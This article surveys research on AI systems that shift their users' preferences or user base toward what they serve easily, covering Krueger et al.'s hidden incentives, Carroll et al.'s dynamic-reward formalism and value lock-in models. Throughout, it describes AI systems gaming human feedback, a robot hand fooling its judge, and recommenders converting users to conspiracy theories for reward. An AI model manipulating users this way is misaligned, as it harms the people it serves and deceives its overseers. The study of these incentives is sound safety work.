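# AI assistants that reshape users and their surroundings to make their own tasks easier

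## What it means for an assistant to make its own task easier

An AI system scored by users' clicks, ratings or return visits can raise its score by serving people better, or by changing them and their surroundings so that a larger share of their requests are ones it already handles well. The second method leads to *drift toward the easily served* (*drift* for short), a lasting change in users or their surroundings toward whatever a system already handles best. Researchers in recommender systems, machine-learning theory and AI safety have all encountered versions of this drift, and each field has its own names for it.

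A program that recommends news articles may be graded on how accurately it predicts what users will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe two ways for that accuracy to rise. The program can make better predictions, or it can make its users easier to predict, by driving off the people whose clicks are hard to guess or by changing what the remaining ones like. For news, they regard the second way as a form of cheating, because the program has changed the task instead of solving it. But both ways earn the same grade, because the program's makers specified accuracy without specifying how to achieve it.

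An assistant can raise its overall score without getting better at any task by moving its users toward requests it already handles well. Suppose it satisfies 90% of requests of type A (drafting emails, say) and 60% of requests of type B (checking contracts). If users send the two types in equal numbers, its overall score is 75%. If the mix moves to 70% A and 30% B, the score becomes 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60, which is 81%. The gain equals the shift in the mix (20 percentage points) times the gap in skill (30 points), so an assistant with more uneven skills gains more from the same shift, and one that does everything equally well gains nothing. The shift can even hide a decline. If the assistant slipped to 88% on A and 57% on B while the mix moved, its score would still rise to just under 79%.

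The obvious safeguard is to hold the mix of tasks fixed when comparing two versions of a system. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical treatment of changes to the software around an AI agent, defines two quantities for this purpose. The first is the new version's improvement on the tasks the current version receives. The second is the difference between the two versions' scores when each faces the tasks it brings about. In the example, the first is zero and the second is six points. A company that tracks only its live satisfaction rate is measuring something close to the second.

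### Policies, rewards and horizons

A system's *policy* is the rule, usually learned, by which it chooses its next action from what it has seen. Its *reward* is the number that training tries to make large, such as clicks, ratings or thumbs-up. In the standard formalism, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out before extending it to people whose preferences change, training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over H steps:

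E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R₍H−1₎]

H is the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps that count toward the reward. A *myopic* system has a horizon of one, so only the present step counts.

The horizon matters because influence often lowers satisfaction now and raises it later. Suppose the assistant above can nudge a B user toward wanting A. The nudge annoys the user, so expected satisfaction on that request falls from 60 to 50, but it rises to 90 on every later request. Over a horizon of one request, the nudge lowers the total by ten points. Over two, it raises the total from 120 to 140, and the gain grows with each further request. Some influence raises satisfaction immediately, though, so a short horizon does not rule it out.

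Chat assistants get much of their reward from *training on human feedback*, in which people compare or rate the system's answers and training makes the kind they preferred more likely. In their survey *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out that doing what people want and getting their approval can look identical during training, so no one can be sure which of the two a system has learned. They cite a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead exploited the camera's line of sight so that it only appeared to hold the ball, and the human judge approved. Carroll and colleagues see the same risk in language models, where flattery, an authoritative tone or withheld information can win a rater over. Winning good ratings by influencing the rater instead of doing the task better is called *feedback gaming*. It becomes drift only when the effect on the person lasts, and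 the robot hand misled its judge without changing what the judge wanted.

### Who asks, and what they ask for

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. Ji and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal after its circumstances change. The difference is that in auto-induced shift the system's own behaviour causes the change.

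The shift can take two forms. *Covariate shift* is a change in who uses the system. A media outlet that publishes inflammatory pieces may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Its recommender then looks more accurate, although no reader has changed their mind. *Concept shift* is a change in what a user wants. Krueger and colleagues point to the illusory truth effect, in which people who have seen a fake news story once tend to find it more believable afterwards, and so are presumably more likely to be interested in such stories later.

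The 81% score could come from either. Start with 100 users who send one request each.

| What happens | A requests | B requests | Satisfied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 75 | 75% |
| 29 B users leave | 50 | 21 | 58 | 81% |
| 67 new A users join | 117 | 50 | 135 | 81% |
| 20 B users come to want A instead | 70 | 30 | 81 | 81% |

The middle two rows show covariate shift, and the last shows concept shift. When B users leave, the score rises even though 17 fewer people are satisfied. The percentage alone doesn't show this drop or whether anyone's wishes changed.

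### Four causes that look alike from outside

Even a full count of users and requests would not explain why the mix changed. One possible explanation is that the system has learned a policy that exploits its influence. During training, it tries many actions, and some happen to change users in ways that earn it more reward over the time horizon, so training makes those actions more frequent. This can happen without the developer planning it or the system having a theory of human psychology. Stuart Russell claims that click-maximising algorithms learn in this way to make their users more predictable.

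Drift can also be a by-product of repeated retraining, even when nothing in the procedure rewards influence. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study forecasts that alter the outcome they forecast, and note that developers routinely respond to the resulting shift by retraining on fresh data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with long predicted times. Actual watch time is then the sum of a stable part s, which comes from the video's quality, and β times the predicted time, which the prediction produces. Each retrained model learns the latest sum as its new prediction. If β is between 0 and 1, the prediction settles at s/(1 − β).

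Two videos can have the same quality, worth 10 minutes each, but respond differently to promotion, one weakly (β = 0.2) and the other strongly (β = 0.8). Their predictions settle at 12.5 and 50 minutes. The platform ends up favouring the videos that respond most to its own promotion, even though each round of training only fits the latest data. Shortening the horizon would not help, because no round of training takes later rounds into account. Hardt's results are fairly reassuring about runaway loops. A strong enough penalty on large predictions makes the process settle even when β exceeds 1, and if promotion affects all videos alike, the settled predictions stay proportional to quality. But the penalty does not remove the distortion between videos that respond differently. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on learning systems, states more bluntly that success in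 this setting amounts to making the population highly predictable.

Retraining can change the user base as well. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) considers a speech recogniser that makes more errors on minority accents. Speakers with those accents give up on it, so the next training set contains fewer of them and the next model serves them worse still. In the paper's simulation, two groups began equal in size and equally well served. Chance made one group slightly smaller, training for the average user then favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data. Training to protect the worst-served users, whoever they were, prevented this in simulation and lessened it in an autocomplete task with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small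 jobs.

Some users adapt by their own choice. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which examines why people respond differently to chatbots, describes users who learn which phrasings work and how to get round a chatbot's limits, until "over time the field narrows". Anthropic's January 2026 report on the use of its assistant, Claude, shows the effects. On a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, one Claude model succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person about two hours. In ordinary conversations, the success rate fell to half only at tasks of around 19 hours. The two methods differ in several respects, but Anthropic attributes the gap partly to users breaking complex work into steps and bringing tasks they are more confident will succeed. Nobody steered these users, who had learned what the tool was good for, as people do with any tool.

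Finally, a developer may want the shift and design the assistant to cause it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for assistants that learn individual tastes, but warns that they could gradually move those tastes in commercially or politically valuable directions. It calls this "preference laundering", because the system would appear to be serving wishes that it had created. The paper reports no measured case of this.

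The causes need different responses. Changing the reward may remove a learned policy's incentive to influence people, but it will not bring back speakers whom a retraining loop has driven away, and it is irrelevant if the developer chose the outcome.

### What a claim of drift must establish

Someone who claims that drift has occurred has to show three things, each harder to show than it sounds: that something changed, that the system caused the change, and that the change was toward what the system serves most easily.

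Comparisons between different people can be misleading evidence of whether an assistant changed its users. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report on learning curves that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, as judged by Claude itself. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, so part of it came from what people asked for. It was about 4 points after further controls for factors such as country and choice of model. Experience may have taught these users to get more out of the assistant. But early adopters may have been more technical from the start, and people whom Claude served badly may have quit before they could be counted. A comparison made at one point in time cannot separate these explanations, and only the first involves a change in any person.

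Following the same people over time gives better evidence. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tracked about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through six months of 2024. Individuals barely changed what they used it for, although across all users text generation grew from 6.1% to 11.6% of tasks and website navigation shrank from 5.3% to 1.7%. Most of that shift came from new users who arrived with different habits, and nothing in the data indicates that the assistant's behaviour drew them in. The shift does look like drift towards tasks that assistants complete more often. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they also analysed, text generation had the highest completion rate among occasional users (94%) and website navigation the lowest (62%). But these rates are shaky, because they come from a language model's labels, and two human annotators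 who checked a sample agreed with each other only 62% of the time. Individual Copilot users did narrow their use, trying roughly 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject by the end of their time with it, while less active WildChat users broadened theirs.

To tell whether a system caused a change, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Many changes have nothing to do with the system. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash predictor that is trained on summer data and then used when roads are snowy. In Anthropic (2026), a June report on daily rhythms of use, personal conversations rise from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the American filing deadline as on an average day in May. Carroll and colleagues define the comparison precisely for preferences. They consider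 how a person's preferences would have developed under a policy that does nothing (the *natural preference shift*), and say that a system influences the person if preferences develop differently under its own policy. By this standard, the user who gives up on contract questions because the assistant bungles them has changed because of the assistant, even though the decision was the user's own. The standard is hard to apply in practice because no one can observe the same person both with and without the system.

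To test the last requirement, direction, researchers need to measure how well the system handles each kind of request separately from the shift in the mix of requests. Otherwise, they will mistake any change that coincides with a rising score for drift.

### Why influence is not bad in itself

When a car's collision warning works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash doesn't happen, so the system's outputs change its own future inputs. Krueger and colleagues count this as desirable auto-induced shift, because it serves the goal of fewer collisions. It is influence without drift, since the warning makes its own predictions less accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on forecasts that affect what they predict, gives a similar example from medicine, where predicting a disease in time can help prevent it.

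Harm can also occur without drift. Krueger and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted a low risk of pneumonia complications for asthmatic patients. Those patients had done well in the data because they had received more aggressive care. If doctors relaxed that care because of the prediction, they would harm their patients and make the prediction wrong.

A tutor is a harder case, because changing the pupil is the whole job. Carroll and colleagues name educational assistants among the systems whose main value may lie in beneficial influence. A pupil who masters fractions stops asking about them and moves on to algebra, where the tutor may do worse, so good teaching can lower the tutor's score, while endless easy drills can raise it. But a tutor may also teach the pupil to state a problem clearly. This meets every part of the test for drift, because the tutor has caused a lasting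 change that makes the pupil easier to serve, yet few parents would object to it. Whether a given drift is harmful therefore depends on what the influence was for. This is simple to judge with collisions, since drivers want to avoid them both before and after the warning. It is harder when a system changes the preferences the person would use to judge its influence.

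## How a training objective comes to reward influence on the user

The standard mathematics of training cannot represent that difficulty, because it gives the person a single fixed set of preferences. It describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions a system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues replace the reward function with a set of them, and the system's actions can change which function describes the person. They call this a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*.

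### A person whose preferences can change

The process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible states of the person's mind, each written θ
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the system takes action a
- R(s, a, s′; θ), the score that a person in state θ would give to that step

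In the dynamic version, any θ, meaning any viewpoint the person might hold, can score any step, so a person can object today to a future in which an assistant manipulates them and they like it. A simpler fix would be to treat the person's mind as one more feature of the world and keep a single reward function, but that setup is naturally read as scoring each action only once, from the viewpoint the person holds at the time.

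The states in Θ include beliefs, moods and passing appetites as well as preferences, because all of these affect how people score things and the methods that infer rewards from human behaviour cannot reliably separate them. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants an assistant to serve breakfast. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change of reward function, but in their account whether it does depends on the inference method in use. Their term "influence" therefore covers more than changes in preferences.

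The comparison with a do-nothing policy carries over to all of these states. If π is the system's policy and π₀ the one that does nothing, the system influences the person when the sequence of mental states has different probabilities under the two:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀).

An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. If even one optimal policy left the person alone, training could settle on that policy without giving up any reward.

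This definition does not require the system to gain from the influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards only random behaviour. If that behaviour happens to unsettle people, the objective counts as creating an incentive to influence them, even though their reactions add nothing to the reward. Under earlier, narrower definitions, this would have been a side effect. The wider definition covers more harms, but proving that an "incentive" exists does not always prove that manipulation increases reward. The do-nothing policy can also be hard to define. A recommender has to show something, so in one example Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

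### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob becomes or remains a believer if the system shows them to him, and returns to his original views if it does nothing. The scores he gives depend on which views he holds at the time.

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | −100 | 10 |
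| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

If the system is trained on the sum of the scores Bob gives as he goes along, the first conspiracy theory scores −100, because the original Bob hates it. By the next step he is a believer, and each further one scores 100.

| Steps that count | Total if the system always does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
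| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The best policy leaves Bob alone when the horizon is one or two steps, but from three steps on it converts him at once and never stops. Waiting a step before converting him gains only 10 and loses 100, and stopping halfway leaves a believer who scores the silence at −100. So by the definition above, the objective creates an incentive for influence at every horizon of three or more steps, even though no term in it refers to Bob's beliefs.

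The original Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he somehow became a believer, while the believer would want the system always to show it, even if he lapsed. No policy is best according to both versions of Bob, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*. To train a system, a developer has to decide whose scores count, and most developers do so without noticing.

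### Whose judgement the objective uses

Four common training objectives differ only in which θ they use for scoring. Each sums the scores over steps t = 0 to H − 1, and training maximises the expected value of that sum.

| Objective | Quantity | Who judges | Closest training practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) | The person as they are at each step | Recommenders trained on long-run engagement |
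| Final reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₍H₎) | The person as they are at the end | Chat models trained on ratings of finished answers |
| Initial reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀) | The person as they were at the start | Learning a person's preferences once, then training on them over long simulated conversations |
| Myopic reward | R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), one step at a time | The person now, with no later steps counted | Most recommenders in use |

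The matches in the last column are approximate. They assume, among other things, that the system can tell a person's state of mind from its data, and that people in the same state react to the system in the same way. When these assumptions fail, training fits a blend of judgements from many people and moments, which Carroll and colleagues expect to reward influence too. The match can also depend on what counts as a step. When a rater judges a chatbot's whole answer after reading it, the procedure resembles final reward if a step is a single word fragment, but looks myopic if a step is the whole answer. Where paid raters judge other people's conversations, the system's direct incentive is to influence the rater, and any effect on users is indirect.

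**Real-time reward** is the objective under which the system converts Bob. It can favor changes that a person doesn't want either before or after they happen, which limits the defense that Bob's higher scores show he ends up happier. Carroll and colleagues construct an example in which a person initially scores inaction at 5 and interference at 0. After interference, the same person scores inaction at 25 and interference at 20, so they still prefer that the system do nothing. Yet over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while interfering twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The objective therefore favors moving the person into the state where they give high scores, regardless of what they would choose.

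**Final reward** is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight, but of the four objectives it also does the least to discourage influence. Real-time reward at least counts the original Bob's displeasure against converting him. Final reward ignores that displeasure, because Bob rescores the first step as a believer. Even with a horizon of one step, converting him earns 100, compared with 10 for not converting him. Chatbots that game user feedback exploit the same weakness.

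**Initial reward** is safer in one respect, because a system judged by θ₀ gains nothing from making Bob easier to please later. If it starts with the original Bob, it leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to feed him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he drifts back to his old views by chance, the system converts him again, over his objections. This is lock-in, and updating the learned preferences now and then may not end it, because Bob the believer will ask for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which a therapy chatbot learns what a patient called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy habits of thought. It then keeps encouraging those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

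Optimizing initial reward can also move people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons*, a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate it. Judged by θ₀, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, even though as a poet he scores his life at −10 a step. That policy remains the best however negative the score is, so serving someone's original wishes faithfully can leave them arbitrarily dissatisfied.

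A system trained on **myopic reward** would never convert the original Bob, because doing so would earn −100 instead of 10. It would keep a believer supplied, because that earns 100 and stopping earns −100. Myopic reward also gives up much of what a system could achieve by planning ahead, and learners trained only for the next step can sometimes exploit their influence anyway. Carroll and colleagues examine four other objectives. The first judges by the person's natural preference shift, the second forbids any departure from that shift, the third privileges one chosen set of preferences, and the fourth requires that every version of the person gain. They find that each one either permits questionable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

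### How the horizon changes the incentive

Researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons were safer. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by separating three effects that can oppose one another.

A system trained over a longer horizon can learn more kinds of influence. If it takes twenty exchanges to win a user's trust and then exploit it, a system trained on five-exchange conversations is never rewarded for doing so. The same limit keeps the system from learning good influence that takes time, such as teaching a hard concept.

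A longer horizon also gives influence more time to repay its cost, as it did with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that something similar happens in a whole class of cases. Their Theorem 1 covers processes with finitely many states, no randomness, and two possible reward functions, θᴬ and θᴮ. The person starts in θᴬ. Only a particular influence action moves them to θᴮ, and nothing moves them back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that a policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s with the person in θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state of the world just after the influence action. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

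r̄(π, s*, θᴮ) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θᴬ) > ε

for some positive ε, where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the person. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that is optimal by real-time reward changes the person.

If a system can get more reward per step from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then changing them is the best plan over a long enough horizon. The proof is that the system loses a fixed amount of reward in making the change, while its advantage afterwards grows by at least roughly ε with every step, so the advantage eventually exceeds the loss. If the loss is larger, this just takes more steps.

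The theorem does not cover Bob, because he reverts when the system stops. A version of him who stayed converted would easily satisfy its conditions, with long-run averages of 100 and 10. The theorem assumes that changes are one-way, which simplifies the proof but excludes many real changes of mind. It also describes optimal policies, which training may not find. A learner that never tries the influence action will not discover that it increases reward.

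Still, the condition is weak enough to be worrying. The system only has to be able to change the person in a way that makes them easier to satisfy, even if the change is small and the system isn't good at persuasion.

The remaining effect is the opposite, because a longer horizon can include later losses that a short one leaves out. Clickbait is the standard example. A misleading headline gets more engagement now than ordinary news does, but it leaves readers disillusioned with the recommendations, so they engage less later. A system that counts only the next click therefore chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it, but only to protect its own engagement numbers. Carroll and colleagues report that this effect was part of YouTube's motivation for exploring longer horizons.

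But lengthening the horizon to remove the incentive for clickbait may create one for habit-forming strategies, which can earn more reward over the longer period. Other kinds of influence increase total reward only at intermediate horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 a step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence is the better plan only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. In another example, it is the better plan at every odd horizon and at no even one. That case is unlikely to arise in practice, but it shows that no general rule about horizons will remove the incentive. A developer has to know which kinds of influence are possible in a particular product and how soon each would increase total reward.

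### The formalism cannot tell good influence from bad

Bob's story makes it seem obvious which answer is wrong, but Carroll and colleagues show that this impression comes from the story, not the mathematics. They keep every number and transition the same but retell the story with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. When tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and peace and quiet at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and its absence at −100, and she would want nudges even on days when she was tired.

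Many people would side with the original Bob and with the energised Diana. An objective based only on the structure of the problem can't favour both, because the two cases have the same structure. If one assistant served people like Bob and people like Diana, any single rule would treat some of them wrongly.

The description may leave out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is incomplete but doubt that anyone can complete it, even with better data, because the scores are inferred imperfectly from people who are themselves in one state or the other. Someone committed to real-time reward could reply that the two cases are alike, and that converting Bob is correct if the numbers are right. This requires adding up satisfaction across time and treating a point from the original Bob as worth the same as a point from the believer, and philosophers and economists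 dispute both steps. Bob can't protect himself by scoring the conversion at minus a million, because the believer could give equally extreme scores in the other direction.

I think this shows only that momentary scores give too little information to judge influence. It leaves open whether people could provide something better. For example, Diana might say on Sunday evening that she wants her trainer to push her during the week, and Bob might say that he never wants a feed to change his politics. Carroll and colleagues concede that their formalism cannot directly express such wishes about one's own future wishes.

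Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, so the task is to limit it. Their model separately represents the person's beliefs about the world, which Carroll and colleagues had included in θ, and the way a product frames options and asks for input. This distinguishes changes caused by what the system learned to do from changes caused by how its designers built the interface. They then allow the system to pursue its estimate of the person's wellbeing only within limits on how it may change that person.

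One such limit, which Kanwal and Tran call reflective endorsement, requires that the person not look back on the whole course of events with more than a set amount of regret. By itself, this limit has the same weakness as final reward: it would allow Bob's conversion, because Bob regrets nothing once he believes. Kanwal and Tran pair it with other requirements, including bounds on manipulation and a ban on setting a person's short-term wants against their longer-term values. These may well exclude Bob's case, but someone has to choose what to measure and where to set each threshold. The judgement about legitimacy is therefore made in the limits instead of the objective, and there it is at least visible.

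### An assistant that holds people to their past values

Lock-in can also arise when no objective rewards it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants try to reflect their values but learn those values from the past. Each person has a position V in a space of values, the assistant holds an estimate M of that position, and E is the position that would suit current social conditions best. Leaving out random exploration and the pull of friends, each step changes V and M by

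change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here w is how quickly people adapt to their surroundings, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards that estimate. If conditions move at a constant speed v, the person ends up trailing behind them by

v(α + λ) / (λw).

Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be v/w, so the assistant multiplies it by 1 + α/λ. At the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the person lags by 40 steps instead of 20.

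The distance between the person and the assistant's estimate settles at v/λ, which does not depend on α. The assistant therefore seems to understand its user equally well however far both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", because people in their model decide how much to use the assistant by how closely it matches them. Flattery worsens the trap by making the match look closer than it is.

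They also prove that, when conditions move steadily, any increase in α makes the outcome worse. This is less damning than it sounds, because α, which they call "alignment strength", in the equations measures only how hard the assistant pulls people towards its picture of their past. They acknowledge that this usage is unusual. The model gives that pull no benefit to offset the delay, and it defines doing well as matching current conditions, so someone who resists a bad social trend would count as maladapted. The model does contribute the ratio α/λ, which shows that an influential assistant does little harm of this kind if it keeps up with its user, and a lot if it doesn't.

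The lock-in isn't permanent here either. In one simulation, which ended 120 steps after a sudden change in conditions, a strongly influenced population (α = 0.5) was left with outdated values, while a weakly influenced one (α = 0.1) recovered quickly. But if conditions then stay constant, the assistant's estimate eventually catches up and its pull disappears. At the default rates, the single-user equations imply that the slowest part of the gap shrinks by about two-thirds every 46 steps when α is 0.1 and every 128 steps when it is 0.5. The apparent lock-in is therefore a long delay, though it would still matter if a person's values took years to recover.

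The delay grows when society depends on its members' values. Tomašev and colleagues model this by letting E move partly towards the population's average, much as institutions follow public opinion. If institutions and people adapt to each other at the same speed, conditions change at half the speed of the outside forces driving them when the assistants exert no pull, and at a third of that speed under the default settings.

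Other work supports faster updating as a remedy, up to a point. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes two ways a learned reward can fail: it can go stale, or it can be open to exploitation. For staleness, it cites research in which giving older preference data exponentially less weight kept errors bounded as preferences changed. But this remedy assumes that the system didn't cause the change. If it did, the newest data carry the most of its influence, as when Bob's latest preferences are those he holds as a believer. Weighting such data heavily moves training from the problem of initial reward towards the problem of real-time reward.

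Tomašev and colleagues propose a more selective remedy, in which the assistant weakens its pull on the user and learns faster whenever the user falls out of step with current conditions. In simulation, this frees the user after a shock. Weakening the pull alone works less well, because the assistant's estimate stays outdated and the user drifts back towards it once the pull returns. To apply this remedy, however, an assistant would have to measure the distance between V and E, which requires knowing which values suit current conditions. This raises the question of legitimacy again, and an engineer would have to answer it with a number.

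Other recent models concern beliefs and opinions rather than values. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as a whole population becoming confident of something false. In its model, lock-in results from a feedback loop between people and language models combined with too much trust. Its simulations suggest that people's ideas become less varied before lock-in, so the process could be detected early. The paper also reports some loss of variety in WildChat conversations around the release of new model versions, which it describes as partial support for the hypothesis.

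In all of these models the user mostly absorbs the influence, but *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who can resist it. Opinions lie on a scale from −1 to 1, with the user starting at x₀ and the recommended content at u₀. A passive user's opinion ends at ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀, where η is the weight of their original opinion. If x₀ = 0, u₀ = 0.8 and η = 0.5, it ends at 0.4. A user who gradually stops clicking returns to x₀, and one who adjusts their clicking as they go can keep the change in their opinion below a limit they choose.

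In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users who value their original opinions do better in the long run by clicking less and less. But they eventually stop using the recommendations altogether, so they lose any benefit from them and the platform loses clicks. A recommender trained on total clicks over a long period would therefore score better by influencing such users less, while training only on the next click would not account for the later loss.

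## How a learner trained only for the next step can still exploit its influence

Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that a safeguard against learners influencing users can fail even when nobody alters the reward. The safeguard is to train the learner only on the next click, which should remove any reward for changing a user now to get more clicks later. They built two small tests of whether a training procedure leads a learner to use influence that increases its reward only later, then looked for the same behaviour in a simulated news recommender. Their paper started this line of work. Later studies support its main finding but are less favourable about the remedy it proposed.

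### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues use "incentive" more loosely than Carroll and colleagues do. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is *hidden* from that learner. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

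A recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive off users whose clicks are hard to predict. A training method that checks only whether each prediction matched the click hides this incentive, because a user's departure never enters the calculation. If the developer adds a procedure that compares whole recommenders after a while and keeps the most accurate, that procedure reveals the incentive, because a recommender that has lost its hard-to-predict users scores better. The recommender may still not act on the incentive, perhaps because learning which articles put people off is too hard.

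Developers often rely on incentives staying hidden without knowing it. A seemingly harmless change to the training method can then reveal one, even though the reward stays the same. Hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour, so users' preferences may still shift as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive, since a system with an incentive to keep preferences fixed would have reason to stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

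### A guess that makes the next guess easier

In the first test, a learner guesses two random numbers at every step, with no information to help it. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of v, unless the learner's previous guess for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly zero.

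The learner's loss is its squared error. A guess of c for the second number has an expected squared error of 1 + c², so a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the loss. In return, it removes v from the loss at the next step. If v is 1, the expected losses are:

| | First step | Each later step |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess zero for both | 2 | 2 |
| Always guess just above 0.5 for the second number | 2.25 | 1.25 |

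With this trick, the learner loses on the step where it makes the guess and gains on the next. The gain outweighs the loss whenever v exceeds 0.25, but a learner that counts only the present step should never use the trick.

Plain learners using stochastic gradient descent passed this test. This method moves each guess a little towards the number that has just appeared. Because the numbers average zero, the guesses settle near zero, and the method does not account for a guess's effect on the next variance.

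Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. Each learner trains as before in an *inner loop*. Every T steps, an *outer loop* ranks the learners, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Each copy keeps what the original learned as well as its settings, so the outer loop can select directly for a guess above 0.5.

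The ranking used only the loss on the last step of each interval, but it was less short-sighted than the inner loop because a learner's previous guess had set the variance on that step. With v at 1, a learner whose previous guess was above 0.5 would have a loss of 1.25 on that step, compared with 2 for one that had guessed zero. Large populations trained this way often failed the test.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

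The second test gives a learner two actions, which Krueger and colleagues call "cooperate" and "defect" after the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this test, the other player is the learner one step earlier.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −½ | −1 |
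| Cooperated last step | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the present step but reduces the reward on the next step by a full point. A learner that always defects averages −½ per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Despite its name, cooperation counts as failure in this test, because the learner gives up reward now to put itself in a better position later. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories involved the same trade-off.

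The learner cannot see its previous action, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. The plain version trained only on immediate reward, using REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely according to the reward that follows it. It learned to defect, which passed the test. Under population-based training, learners often came to cooperate, which failed it. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner for the outer loop to copy.

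Failures were also more common when the intervals between selections were shorter, and learners failed even when T was 1 and selection followed every step. This is odd if the outer loop's longer horizon is the whole problem. Krueger and colleagues concluded that two mechanisms were involved and ran a control experiment for each.

### Two ways to reward the past by accident

The first mechanism is the longer time scale. An outer loop that acts every ten steps can respond to the effect of earlier actions on later rewards, even if the inner loop cannot. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner, which adjusted the first learner to raise its total reward over T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer time scale is the cause. The result also shows that the failure does not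 depend on copying and overwriting learners.

The second mechanism is a correlation between a learner's current action and its situation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to receive the benefit of that earlier choice now. A procedure that compares learners' current rewards therefore credits the current action with a reward that the earlier one produced.

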